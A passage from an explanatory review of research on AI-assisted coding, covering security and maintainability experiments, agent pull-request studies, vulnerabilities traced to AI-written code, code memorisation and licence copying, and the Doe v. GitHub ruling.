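People who had written insecure code also trusted the assistant more. On the folder task, the average trust rating was 4.0 out of 5 among people with insecure answers and 1.5 among those with secure ones. Random assignment doesn't help with this comparison, because knowing more about security could make a person both warier of the assistant and better at the task. Some averages come from very few people. For encryption, people with insecure answers rated the security of their answers at 3.5 with Codex and 2.0 without it, but the 2.0 is an average of only two people's ratings.

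The professionals were overconfident with or without Copilot. After 44 tasks done with Copilot, three developers said their solution was not secure, and after 44 done without it, eight did, but the difference was not statistically significant. Most developers in both conditions said they had solved the task securely, so Copilot can't be the main reason for their overconfidence.

Developers also rarely ask assistants for secure code. Only two of the 44 participants in Mousavi and colleagues' study deliberately mentioned security to Copilot, although five others pasted in a sentence from the task description that mentioned a secure connection. In *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), an observational study of 15 professional engineers, none included security requirements in their first prompt, even those who had just described the relevant dangers in an interview.

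Developers might have gotten safer code by asking Copilot for a security review. Mousavi and colleagues went back to 38 of the saved conversations and asked Copilot to review the code against security best practices. It corrected the encryption version in 13 of 14 cases and added the missing certificate check in 42%. But in the Gmail task it didn't mention three of the flaws, including the lack of a standard protection against someone intercepting the login code. Because the researchers made these requests themselves after the experiment, the results don't show whether developers would have noticed what Copilot missed.

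### Changing somebody else's code later

*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) tested how easily other people can change AI-assisted code. In the first phase, developers added a feature to a small Java web application for finding recipes, some with an assistant and some without. In the second, 75 new developers each received one of the resulting programs at random and had to extend it without AI. Forty got code written with an assistant, and 35 got code written without one. Over 90% of the volunteers were professionals.

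| Second phase | Starting from AI-assisted code | Starting from unassisted code |
|---|---|---|
| Median time | 136 minutes | 173 minutes |
| Code quality score (1 to 10) | 8.49 | 8.44 |
| Median share of lines covered by tests | 70% | 70% |

None of the differences was statistically significant. Despite the 37-minute gap in time, the data are compatible with anything from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower. Borg and colleagues had calculated that they needed 128 people in this phase. With 75, they had a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect and a 17% chance of detecting a small one. The experiment makes a very large effect unlikely, but it could have missed a moderate benefit or harm.

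In the first phase, participants chose whether to use an assistant, because the researchers feared that habitual users would cheat if told to work without one. The AI group included more Java beginners. In the second phase, the researchers assigned the programs to participants at random, so the comparison between the two collections of code is fair, but any difference between them could come from the people who wrote the code as well as from the tools. The researchers adjusted for self-rated Java skill, which removes only some of this problem.

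The quality score comes from CodeScene, the company where Borg works. It averages over the whole application, including files nobody touched, so a bad change to one function would barely affect it. One possible warning sign is that 55% of the people extending AI-assisted code made an already complicated function worse, compared with 31% of those extending unassisted code. But the people extending AI-assisted code also simplified such functions more often, 20% against 9%, so they may have had more complicated functions to work on.

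*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) tested agents instead of human developers. The agents, which used four models including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, built on code written by other agents and code written by people. The paper concludes that agent code creates maintenance work that builds up as others reuse and extend it, and that the usual measures of code quality mostly fail to explain this work. This doesn't contradict the result of Borg and colleagues, whose participants wrote their code with late-2024 assistants and mostly steered the work themselves. But it suggests that their result shouldn't be extended to code that an agent wrote alone, and that similar quality scores are not enough to show that code is equally easy to change.

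### Experiments that mainly measure speed

Larger experiments have usually measured how much developers produce. Borg and colleagues describe three trials that Cui and colleagues combined, with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third company. Developers with Copilot completed 26% more tasks a week. The only measure of quality was how often the software built successfully. This rate was significantly lower with Copilot at Accenture, but no different across the three companies together. In a six-week experiment at ANZ Bank with about 100 participants, Chatterjee and colleagues found fewer bugs in code written with Copilot, but the tasks were algorithm exercises in Python.

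METR's two trials also measured time. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 16 developers did 246 real tasks on projects they knew well. Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, although afterwards they believed it had cut the time by 20%. In a follow-up with 57 developers, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the time by 18% for returning developers and by 4% for new recruits, but both margins of error include no effect. METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because many developers refused to do half their work without AI or held back the tasks where they expected it to help most.

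Experiments on the quality of what people write with coding agents are harder to find. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) called human studies of agentic coding "emerging but sparse". Recruiting people, running the sessions and reading the code by hand take time, so Mousavi and colleagues' July 2026 paper reports results for GPT-4o. A current agent might well check the server's certificate unprompted, and it would probably test its own code, which a completion tool of 2022 couldn't do. The developers' habit of not asking about security may change more slowly than the models, but it matters less if the agent handles security by default.

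METR's recruitment problem will affect these experiments too. One alternative it is considering is to give all participants the same fixed tasks, as Perry and colleagues and Sandoval and colleagues did. That would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but those least willing to work without an agent could still decline to take part.

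## AI-written code in public repositories

Developers who refuse to work without an agent can make an experiment unreliable, but many of them leave a record of their work on GitHub. Researchers can see what an agent proposed, whether the project accepted it, and what happened to the code afterwards. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) cites a study of more than 120,000 projects that estimated coding agent adoption at 22% to 29% in February 2026. However, it is often unclear which code an agent wrote, and changes were not randomly assigned to agents.

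### Recognising AI-written code

Some agents, such as GitHub Copilot's agent and Devin, open pull requests from their own bot accounts, which are easy to search for. Others leave marks in work that appears under a developer's account. Codex normally works on a branch (a parallel copy of the project) whose name starts with `codex/`, and Claude Code names Claude as a co-author in a trailer, a line at the end of the message describing a commit (a saved set of changes).

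Developers can delete these marks, which makes the agent's work look like their own. Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, notes that developers open pull requests from Codex and Claude Code, and most of those from Cursor, under their own accounts. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that fewer than 2% of Codex's commits carry a mark, so a study that searched only commits would miss nearly all of Codex's work. In these studies, "human" code is code on which the researchers found no mark, so some of it is probably AI-written.

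A pull request marked as an agent's may also contain human work. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that agents had signed every commit in only 54% of the merged agent pull requests they examined, excluding those from Codex.

Some developers say in a code comment that they used AI. In *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, Schreiber and Tippe (2025) searched GitHub for phrases such as "by ChatGPT" and "using GitHub Copilot". This method finds AI-written code that has no other sign of its origin, but it misses code whose developers don't mention AI, and Schreiber and Tippe suspect that it overrepresents students and beginners. The comments also rarely show where the AI-written code ends, so they treated everything below a comment as AI-written.

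A classifier guesses from the code itself whether AI wrote it, so it doesn't need identifying marks. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, 2026) cites 2023 research that could identify AI code by its vocabulary and syntax. But when AI code is rare, false alarms make up more of what a classifier flags, just as they do for a security scanner when few functions are flawed. A classifier trained on one model's code may also miss code from newer models.

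### What a merge rate measures

Many studies of agents' pull requests use the dataset from *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026). It contains 932,791 pull requests from Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code, collected up to 1 August 2025. A smaller set of 33,596, from 2,807 projects with more than 100 stars, also includes the reviews, comments and code changes. The dataset covers the agents of spring and summer 2025, whose underlying models have since improved a great deal.

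*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) reports that projects merged 24,014 of the pull requests in the smaller set, or 71.5%. Codex raised the overall rate because it supplied 65% of the pull requests and projects merged 82.6% of them. Projects merged about 51% of the pull requests from the other four agents (6,010 of 11,797).

This is an example of confounding, in which something that varies along with the thing being studied produces a misleading difference. Confounding also distorts comparisons between tasks. In the figures from Ehsani and colleagues, projects merged about 79% of the pull requests for tests and 65% of those for bug fixes. This gap came almost entirely from Codex's larger share of the tests, rather than from agents being better at writing tests. Codex wrote 86% of the test pull requests and 54% of the fixes, while the other four agents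 had merge rates of 45% for tests and 46% for fixes.

The mix of tasks doesn't explain Codex's lead, since projects merged 82% of its bug fixes and only 42% of Copilot's. Who opens the pull request may explain more of it. Yoshioka and colleagues found that 77.5% of merged agent pull requests were merged by the account that opened them, compared with 57.6% of human ones. Copilot and Devin open pull requests from bot accounts. If those bots never merged their own work, the developers who opened the other three agents' merged pull requests also merged well over 90% of them.

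Merging your own pull request is normal in a small project, but it is much weaker evidence of quality than acceptance by maintainers who don't know who wrote the code, as in METR's study. Developers who use Codex can also discard a poor attempt before opening a pull request, whereas Copilot's agent opens pull requests itself.

Projects also differ in how readily they merge pull requests. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) studied Python projects up to November 2025. Its statistical model gives each project its own baseline likelihood of merging, which reduces the advantage an agent gains from working mainly in projects that accept nearly everything. The table shows the percentage of pull requests merged. Ehsani and colleagues count pull requests that were still open as unmerged, while Mazloomzadeh and colleagues count only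 closed ones.

| Agent | Ehsani and colleagues | Python projects, unadjusted | Python projects, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 82.6 | 90.7 | 73.5 |
| Cursor | 65.2 | 54.5 | 63.9 |
| Claude Code | 59.0 | 79.1 | 84.3 |
| Devin | 53.8 | 37.7 | 43.0 |
| GitHub Copilot | 43.0 | 70.3 | 59.6 |

The adjustment puts Claude Code ahead of Codex, but the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.18), and the data include only 191 Claude Code pull requests, from 22 projects. Neither ranking is good evidence that one agent writes better code than the other.

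### Comparisons with human pull requests

In the same Python projects, maintainers merged about 85% of human pull requests and 78% of those from agents, or 55% excluding Codex's. Humans and agents did different work, because developers used agents mostly for repetitive, well-defined tasks. The agents' rate also excludes projects that ban AI-written pull requests, because AIDev leaves them out.

Comparing the same people's work removes some of these differences. Farrag cites a study by Watanabe and colleagues, who found that projects merged pull requests made with Claude Code less often than human ones from the same developers. But the developers chose which jobs to give Claude Code. If they gave it the tedious ones, or the ones they cared about least, that alone could change the merge rate.

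Researchers can sometimes better estimate AI's causal effect by studying an event that changed who had access to it. Li and colleagues cite a study of a temporary regional block on language models, which estimated that productivity fell by 6.4% during the block. Developers didn't choose the block, so the estimate is less likely to reflect differences in their skill or tasks. That study measured productivity, and AIDev contains no similar event that researchers could use to estimate an effect on code quality.

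Farrag studied review comments on pull requests by agents and humans. Of 92,042 comments on agents' pull requests, up to September 2026, 6.5% named something in the project outside the proposed change. The true share is probably higher, because the matching program misses many references. In one such comment, on an agent's documentation about evaluating tables of data, the reviewer suggested giving more prominence to another existing function, which the reviewer thought was the more common choice for large batches. The odds of such a comment rose by about a third for every tenfold increase in the number of code files. Human pull requests in the same projects showed a similar rise, and Farrag found no reliable difference between the two. A steeper rise for agents would have supported the idea that these comments reflect agents' poor knowledge of a project.

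### Why projects turn agents' work down

Ehsani and colleagues sampled 600 unmerged pull requests and read the 562 that were still available. The most common outcome, in 228 cases, was that nobody gave the pull request a meaningful review before it closed. Another 142 duplicated work in other pull requests. In 133 cases the code was at fault, usually because it failed the project's automatic checks. Maintainers' other complaints included changes that were too large to review and features nobody wanted.

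In *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?*, Alam, Mondal and Roy (2026) did the same for 326 bug fixes that projects had closed without merging. In 22.1% of cases, another pull request had already solved the problem. Failed tests accounted for 18.1% and wrong or incomplete fixes for 15.3%. Together with build and deployment failures, these technical faults account for about 39%, compared with 24% in the broader sample.

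Rejection is therefore a poor measure of how often agents write bad code. The reasons for rejection may still understate how often they do, because a maintainer who ignores a pull request after seeing that it is hopeless leaves the same record as one who never looked.

The reasons fixes are rejected also depend on the agent. In the sample that Alam and colleagues read, failed tests explained 50 of Codex's 91 rejected fixes but only 6 of Copilot's 148. More than half of Devin's rejected fixes were closed after a long period without activity. Codex may have run into more failing tests, or the developers who used it may have been stricter about them.

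### Fixes after the merge

Laboratory studies usually examine code only as the model produced it, but public repositories also record later changes. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues followed 6,774 merged pull requests from agents and 5,044 from humans in the same group of projects to see which needed repairs. They looked for a later pull request that was labelled as a fix, was merged into the same project within 30 days, and changed at least one of the same files. They found one after 22.9% of the agent merges.

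Popular files change often, so many of these fixes were unrelated to the earlier change. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 judge whether each candidate repaired a specific problem introduced by the earlier pull request, which left 4.5%. One of them rechecked a sample and found that 54 of the model's 60 positive verdicts were right.

In the months that both groups cover, 3.7% of agent merges (74 of 2,012) needed such a fix, compared with 2.3% of human merges (95 of 4,063). Within the same projects, the odds were 1.62 times as high for agents, with a margin of error from 1.10 to 2.39. The difference is real but small in absolute terms, about 13 extra fixes per 1,000 merges.

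One possible explanation is that agents write worse code. Another is that developers with an agent find it easier to open a fix, so they repair small faults that other people would leave alone. The agent that made the original change also opened 69.6% of the verified fixes to agents' merges. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared 2,275 merged pull requests from agents with 2,275 from people and found that agents' changes introduced bugs about as often as people's, or less often. Both results may be right, because this study traced bugs back to the changes that caused them instead of looking for nearby fixes, and it covered only Python projects.

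Merges that will need fixing are hard to predict. Within a project, a pull request with ten times as many commits as another had 6.1 times the odds of a later fix, after adjusting for the number of files. Work that went through many rounds before the merge probably tended to be harder, for people as well as agents.

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues also summarise research on how long agents' code lasts. Rahman and Shihab used survival analysis to estimate how long code goes before someone changes it. Developers changed agent code less often than human code, but a larger share of the changes to agent code were corrections. Code can last because it works or because nobody looks at it, and survival rates don't show which.

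Takerngsaksiri and colleagues report that *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) found that 22.7% of the static-analysis issues agents had introduced were still in the latest version of the projects. The rest were gone because someone had fixed them or had deleted or rewritten the code around them. In hysteria2, a project the paper cites, one commit introduced a command run through the system shell, where an attacker might be able to add commands, and another removed the shell to make the code safer.

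The 22.7% figure is weak evidence about whether agents leave more lasting problems than people do. A comparison would require the same figure for human code of the same age in the same projects, since recent issues have had less time to disappear. Static analysis also flags style issues, which a project may reasonably leave unfixed.

### Security flaws in published code

Schreiber and Tippe collected 7,703 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript files in February 2024, more than nine in ten of them attributed to ChatGPT. After they removed false matches, 7,117 files remained. CodeQL, a scanner also used in several laboratory studies, found at least one weakness with a CWE number in 861 of these (12.1%). Python files had the highest rates, 16.2% for ChatGPT and 18.5% for Copilot, while JavaScript files had a rate of about 9% for both.

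These rates are lower than most from laboratory tasks that invite a flaw, as one would expect from ordinary files. The AI may not have introduced all of the weaknesses. In half of the cases, the first weakness was more than 43 lines below the comment crediting the tool, far enough for a person to have written the code in between. Schreiber and Tippe also had no comparable set of human-written files.

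The paper's ranking of the tools is unreliable. It reports one weakness per 1,739 lines of Copilot's Python and one per 399 lines of ChatGPT's, and recommends Copilot for secure Python on that basis. Dividing the paper's total lines by its total weaknesses gives one weakness per 163 lines for Copilot and one per 229 for ChatGPT, which reverses the order.

An older study, *Security Weaknesses of Copilot-Generated Code in GitHub Projects* (2023), examined 733 snippets generated by Copilot and two similar tools. It found weaknesses in 29.5% of the Python snippets and 24.2% of the JavaScript ones. These higher rates could come from differences in the tools, the scanning, or how the researchers found the snippets.

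Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* starts with vulnerabilities that people have confirmed and published, because a scanner's warning may never matter in practice. Most of these vulnerabilities have a CVE number, which identifies an entry in a public catalogue of known flaws. The researchers take the commit that fixed a flaw and use the project's history to find the commit that added the faulty lines. They check that earlier commit for the signatures of 40 AI tools and use a language model to judge whether it introduced the flaw.

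The published count for 1 May 2025 to 24 March 2026 includes 78 vulnerabilities, 43 of them rated critical or high. One was in OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant that people can reach through chat apps. It was supposed to obey only approved users, but it accepted a display name as proof of identity, so an attacker could get in by changing their display name to an approved user's ID. A test of one isolated function might miss this, because the flaw depends on what the chat app lets its users change. The entry also shows that the faulty code got into released software, which flaw rates measured in a laboratory cannot show.

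The 78 came from 46,831 published advisories, but dividing one number by the other would understate AI's share, because the researchers could trace a fix for only 24% of the advisories and AI code without a signature was not counted. In The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, Hanqing Zhao of Georgia Tech called the count, then 74, a lower bound and estimated that the true number was five to ten times higher. Zhao based this on projects such as OpenClaw, which had more than 300 advisories, of which only about 20 showed clear signs of AI. OpenClaw appears to rely on AI unusually heavily, so the multiplier may be too high for software in general.

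The count can't be used to rank the tools either. Claude Code was involved in eight of the ten latest entries on the project's page, but it adds its name to its commits, while Codex leaves almost no trace in its own. A fair comparison would also have to account for how much code each tool had written.

The monthly figures rose from 6 in January 2026 to 15 in February and 35 in March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. If more people used agents that sign their commits, the figures would rise like this even if the code were no less secure than before. Later figures will be even harder to interpret because AI is now also used to find vulnerabilities. The Decoder's *Security vulnerability reports have exploded since AI models started hunting for bugs* describes a surge in reports that began in April, when Anthropic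 announced Claude Mythos Preview. In June, 21 organisations reported about 1,500 high-severity and critical vulnerabilities, more than 3.5 times the previous monthly record.

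## Copied code and licences: tests for memorisation, and the law

Researchers test whether a model reproduces other people's code by giving it the beginning of a file from its training data and measuring how closely its continuation matches the original. A project's history can't show whether code written by a model was copied.

A model can produce a close match to existing code without having memorised it. Most programmers would write nearly the same Python function to open a file and count its lines, and so would a model that had never seen anyone else's version. The ideal test would be to train the model twice, with and without the file, and count a match as memorisation only if the model trained without the file failed to produce it. Doing this for every file would be too expensive, so researchers use substitutes.

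### Telling copies from coincidences

In *LiCoEval*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2024) looked for features that occur only in copied code. They used WizardCoder, whose training data is public, and collected 10,000 Python functions from that data and 10,000 that were almost certainly not in it. They gave the model each function's first line and description, along with the code above it, and had the model write the body.

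Similar text wasn't enough to show that WizardCoder had copied a function, because it reproduced a few simple functions exactly without having seen them. The researchers therefore counted an answer as a copy only if the original had more than 10 lines and a cyclomatic complexity above 3, the text similarity was above 0.6, and at least one comment was identical, since two programmers seldom describe the same code in the same words. Only 24 answers met this standard, all of them for functions in the training data.

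In a second round with new functions and an additional model, 33 answers met the criterion, again all for functions in the training data. Five developers and three lawyers then compared each answer with its original without knowing where either came from. On average, a reviewer ruled out independent creation for 32 of the 33.

The standard gives few false alarms but misses some copies, so rates based on it are better read as minimums. One answer had a similarity of 0.88 to a 27-line original and still didn't count as a copy, because the original had few branches and the two shared no comments.

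### How often models copied, and whether they knew the licence

Xu and colleagues then built a benchmark of 4,187 Python functions from widely reused files that state their licence at the top. The median function came from a file that appears in 54 projects. Fourteen models completed the functions, and whenever a model produced a copy, they asked it for the licence. The table gives results for six of the models.

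| Model | Copies | Named the right permissive licence | Named the right copyleft licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codestral 22B | 91 (2.17%) | 77% of 87 | 0 of 4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84 (2.01%) | 71% of 79 | 2 of 5 |
| GPT-4o | 47 (1.12%) | 85% of 41 | 0 of 6 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 37 (0.88%) | 0% of 36 | 0 of 1 |
| Qwen2 7B | 20 (0.48%) | 95% of 20 | no copies |
| StarCoder2 15B | 13 (0.31%) | 23% of 13 | no copies |

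The high scores for permissive licences are less impressive because about 84% of the permissively licensed functions in the benchmark use Apache 2.0. A model that always answered "Apache" would get roughly 84% of the permissive cases right and none of the copyleft ones, which is almost exactly GPT-4o's result. Xu and colleagues suspect that some companies filter out admissions of copyleft copying, but always guessing "Apache" would produce the same pattern.

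Copyleft code makes up 27% of the benchmark but only 25 of the 435 copies the models made. A likely reason is that some developers leave copyleft code out of their training data. StarCoder2 made no copyleft copies, which Xu and colleagues credit to its careful licence detection. But it made only 13 copies in total, and even if its copies were copyleft as often as the average model's, there would be none among the 13 nearly half the time.

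The tested models date from 2024, and the benchmark consists of functions that programmers have copied many times, which makes them easier to memorise than most code. The percentages show that models copy code and do not reliably identify its source, but they are poor estimates of how much copied code a programmer gets from a current agent.

### Copying the logic without the words

A model can also reproduce what a function does with different code. Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, measured this by running the code. They compared a model trained on a function with a reference model, usually a checkpoint of the same model from before that stage of training. Both models received the function's first line and some of the code above it, but no description.

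An agent then ran the original and both answers in about ten situations with different inputs and recorded each version's behaviour, including errors and files written. A function counted as functionally memorised if the trained model's version behaved like the original at least 80% of the time, its text was not close to the original, and the reference model's version behaved differently. In one example, the trained model reproduced the original's fixed values for particular cities in a completely reorganised function, while the reference model produced unrelated logic.

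The researchers used only functions that another model judged to contain logic worth protecting. The 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3, an open model, had functionally memorised between 1.0% and 3.4% of them, depending on the programming language and dataset. Two older models, StarCoder and CrystalCoder, had functionally memorised 0.3% to 0.5%. Comparing text would have missed 92% of the cases that the tests found in OLMo 3.

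Comparing against reference models is an imperfect substitute for the ideal test. The trained model had seen a lot of other code that its reference had not, so it may sometimes have matched the original because it was better at programming. But that can't easily explain the city values, because a good programmer couldn't guess them from the function's first line.

Running the tests took two to five minutes per function. Using a language model to judge whether two functions do the same thing was faster, and it found 68% of the matches while wrongly flagging 1% of the non-matches. But only about 2% of the functions it judged were real matches, so about four in ten of those it flagged would be false matches.

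### Context, repetition and temperature

In *On the Possibility of Breaking Copyleft Licenses When Reusing Code* (2025), Colombo, Mariani and colleagues asked GPT-4 to write each of 6,917 Java methods from popular copyleft projects five times. Given only a method's first line and description, GPT-4 produced at least one close look-alike for 3.35% of the methods. When the prompt also contained the rest of the class (the group of related methods around the missing one), it did so for 19.5%.

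Colombo and colleagues warn that a programmer who accepts one piece of copyleft code may therefore receive more of it. But the surrounding class also gives the model the project's names and helper methods, so part of the rise may come from ordinary good completion rather than memorisation. The study had no comparison with methods outside the training data, so its results can't separate the two.

Repetition in the training data also affects memorisation. Meeus and colleagues found that Python functions that OLMo 3 reproduced almost word for word had an average of 4.8 near-copies in the data, compared with 0.2 for functions it didn't reproduce. Functions it reproduced only in behaviour had few near-copies in wording, but an average of 83 functions with similar meaning, compared with 14. MinHash, which most corpus builders use to remove near-copies, would leave nearly all of those 83 in place.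 The analysis included functions that the reference model could also write, so some of the reproduced functions may simply be common code. The 32-billion-parameter model functionally memorised 20% to 70% more than the 7-billion one.

The effect of temperature is smaller and less consistent. In Colombo and colleagues' tests, raising it from 0 to 1 increased the share of methods with at least one look-alike in five attempts from 2.05% to 3.35%, probably because five varied attempts give more chances of a match. The share with high average similarity fell slightly, from 1.89% to 1.48%. A temperature of 2 reduced copying among the methods most prone to it, but settings that high tend to make code worse. The researchers also told GPT-4 not to copy any known implementation, and concluded that it showed no sign of detecting when its code was subject to a restrictive licence.

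### Why permissive training data isn't enough

Training only on permissively licensed code, as BigCode did for the first version of The Stack, reduces the risk of copying copyleft code, but programmers must still give credit for the code a model copies. Of the 435 copies in LiCoEval, 410 were of permissively licensed functions. A programmer who publishes one of these without its notice breaks the licence. Naming the licence is not enough, because the notice also includes the copyright holder's name. The Apache licence requires a statement of any changes as well.

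The licence labels can also be wrong. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* notes that automatic detection excludes some code that developers could use and lets through some that they can't. BigCode had excluded copyleft repositories, but Xu and colleagues still found copyleft code in WizardCoder's training data, often because a file's licence differed from its project's. *CodeIPPrompt*, a 2023 study by Yu and colleagues, had already listed inconsistent licensing among the causes of copying.

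An example from Colombo and colleagues shows how hard it can be to decide whose licence applies. A method called `minimumBribes` in a copyleft project counts how many people in a queue have overtaken others and prints "Too chaotic" if anyone has overtaken too many. GPT-4 wrote a nearly identical method, including the message. But the method solves an exercise from the practice site HackerRank that requires this exact message, and thousands of people have published solutions. GPT-4 had evidently learned the exercise, but the match doesn't show that it did so from the copyleft project.

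A GPL function that someone has pasted into an MIT project is still under the GPL, whatever licence a corpus lists for it, because only the copyright owner can change the terms. A programmer who traces generated code to the MIT project and credits it would be following the wrong licence in good faith. A programmer who knows the true source can either release the program under the GPL or replace the function. Neither step is needed for code that a model wrote independently.

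### Tools that look for the source

The simplest protection is a filter in the assistant, such as GitHub Copilot's setting that blocks suggestions matching public code. Xu and colleagues cite an October 2022 complaint by the programmer Tim Davis, who wrote that Copilot had produced large chunks of his code with the setting on, without attribution or its LGPL licence. One complaint doesn't show how often the filter fails.

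Filters that look for exact text miss copies with renamed variables. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, 2026) presents HybridSourceTracker, a search tool built to cope with renaming. It turns a fragment of code into a list of numbers that represents its content and finds the 100 stored snippets with the most similar lists. It then uses Winnowing, a standard method for detecting plagiarism, to rank those snippets by how many short runs of characters they share with the fragment.

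The researchers cut fragments from a collection of 100,000 snippets, renamed some of the words, and searched for the originals. In the table, a tool that always ranks the right source first scores 100, and one that always ranks it second scores 50. OLMoTrace looks for exact matches.

| Length of fragment | HybridSourceTracker | Winnowing alone | OLMoTrace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 tokens | 10.5 | 20.4 | 26.1 |
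| 30 tokens (about 4 lines) | 68.9 | 68.3 | 39.2 |
| 60 tokens (about 6 lines) | 89.6 | 84.2 | 44.3 |
| 120 tokens (about 11 lines) | 95.4 | 91.3 | 53.4 |

No tool can identify the source of a line or two of code, which is reasonable because so short a fragment may have many sources. The comparison with OLMoTrace seems unfair because the researchers apparently applied the renaming step to all of OLMoTrace's fragments but only half of the other tools' fragments. The main advantage over Winnowing is speed, since Winnowing takes ten times as long to search ten times as much code.

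Every fragment in these tests had a true source in the collection. A programmer's code usually has none, and the scores don't show how often the tool would suggest a source for it anyway. A real corpus also holds billions of files, with many more look-alikes. The tool can search only training data that the model's developer has released.

CodeGenLink, an extension for Copilot, avoids that last problem by searching the web (Bifolco, Annicchiarico and colleagues, *CodeGenLink*, 2025). It prompts a language model for links related to the generated code, extracts the code on those pages, and keeps only close matches. It then looks up the licence, for instance in the project's GitHub record.

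When CodeGenLink filtered links by detecting cloned code, 88% to 90% of those it showed were relevant at the filter's loosest setting, and all were relevant at the strictest. These figures rest on few links. For 100 tasks from one benchmark, the search returned 263 links, and human reviewers judged only 14 of them highly relevant. The tool identified the licence correctly for 223 of the 240 links where it found one, but it found none for more than half of the links, often because they led to blogs and tutorials. Bifolco and colleagues couldn't measure how many true sources the tool missed, because nobody has a list of them. A programmer can treat a match as a reason to check further, but the absence of a match is only weak evidence that the code is original.

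### Is training lawful?

Copying a protected work to train a model is lawful in the United States if the owner's licence allows it or it counts as fair use, a defence that allows some copying without the owner's permission. Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say* reports that a California judge found Meta's training on the work of 13 bestselling authors to be fair use. The authors asked for permission to appeal, arguing that courts had already ruled differently on the question.

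That case was about books. Open-source licences already permit copying on conditions such as attribution, so a court hearing a code case would also have to decide whether training on a file triggers those conditions. No court has decided this in *Doe v. GitHub*, the best-known lawsuit over code models. By the time it reached the appeals court, the programmers had three claims left, and none was for copyright infringement.

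### Does an output infringe?

An owner who sues over generated code has to show copying. According to Xu and colleagues, the owner can show either that the other side had access to the work and the result is substantially similar, or that the similarity is too striking for independent creation. Access is easy to argue for public code, since the complaint in *Doe v. GitHub* describes Copilot's training data as including all available public GitHub repositories. The dispute would then mostly be about similarity.

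Copyright covers how an idea is expressed, not the idea itself, so functional memorisation is a bigger worry for companies with secret methods, such as trading rules, than for open-source authors. However, courts have sometimes treated a program's detailed structure as expression.

The same distinction makes it possible to use AI to escape copyleft. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes version 7.0 of chardet, a Python library that detects how text is encoded, as the first high-profile case of AI-assisted relicensing. The paper argues that copyleft worked because rewriting a large program cost more than complying with its licence, and that AI is removing that cost. The economic argument is plausible, but the legal outcome is open. A rewrite that shares no text with the original may still not be independent if the model saw the original in its prompt or its training data.

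### Is leaving out the notice a violation?

*Doe v. GitHub* is mainly about section 1202(b) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law of 1998. The section forbids removing or altering copyright management information, such as the author's name, the copyright notice and the licence terms, knowing that this will help someone infringe copyright. Programmers who had published code on GitHub sued GitHub, its owner Microsoft, and OpenAI. Their complaint gives examples in which Copilot reproduced their code essentially verbatim without the notices.

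The trial judge dismissed the DMCA claim, and the programmers appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The question on appeal was whether section 1202(b) applies only to identical copies (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Doe 1 v. Github*). *Developers asking to revive US copyright claim against AI companies* (Miller and Robertson, 2026) reported that the programmers told the judges in February that it does not, since otherwise anyone could strip a notice and avoid liability by changing a line.

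The companies' supporters argued that the law punishes removing a notice and doesn't require anyone to add one to new work. Authors Alliance (2025) warned in its brief that a wider reading would encourage frivolous lawsuits. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, also filed a brief. In *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, the group's account of the ruling, Mullin (2026) welcomed the court's refusal to turn a narrow provision into a new source of liability.

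The court ruled for the companies on 16 September 2026. Judge Miller (2026), in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*, wrote that the programmers had standing to sue because they had plausibly alleged a substantial risk of injury, but that by their own account Copilot creates new works that never contained the notices, and so removes nothing from an existing copy. On this reasoning, a person who copies a file and deletes its header may be liable, but a company whose model writes the same lines without the header is not, even though the author loses the same credit.

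The ruling is narrower than some of its supporters suggest. The court declined to consider the programmers' argument that the companies had removed notices while preparing the training data, because the programmers hadn't raised it properly. Developers do remove such notices, as Huang and colleagues did for OpenCoder. In the headline of *Doe v. Github* (2026), CCIA, a technology industry association that had filed a brief for the companies, claims that the court "saves AI training". But CCIA itself points out that close similarity can still be circumstantial evidence that somebody removed a notice.

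If training is fair use, a DMCA claim over copyright notices stripped from training data would face another obstacle. In the Meta case, Chhabria (2025) reasoned that a company can't intend to help an infringement if the use it means to help is fair use. By that reasoning, a developer that strips notices for fair-use training would lack the intent the DMCA requires.

Anthropic cited the *Doe v. GitHub* ruling the day after it was issued, in its defence against music publishers who had also brought a DMCA claim, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026).

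The programmers' two remaining claims, for breach of contract, may matter more to open-source authors. The appeal didn't cover these claims. They would depend on whether the companies had agreed to terms such as attribution and then failed to keep them, not on whether anyone removed a notice.
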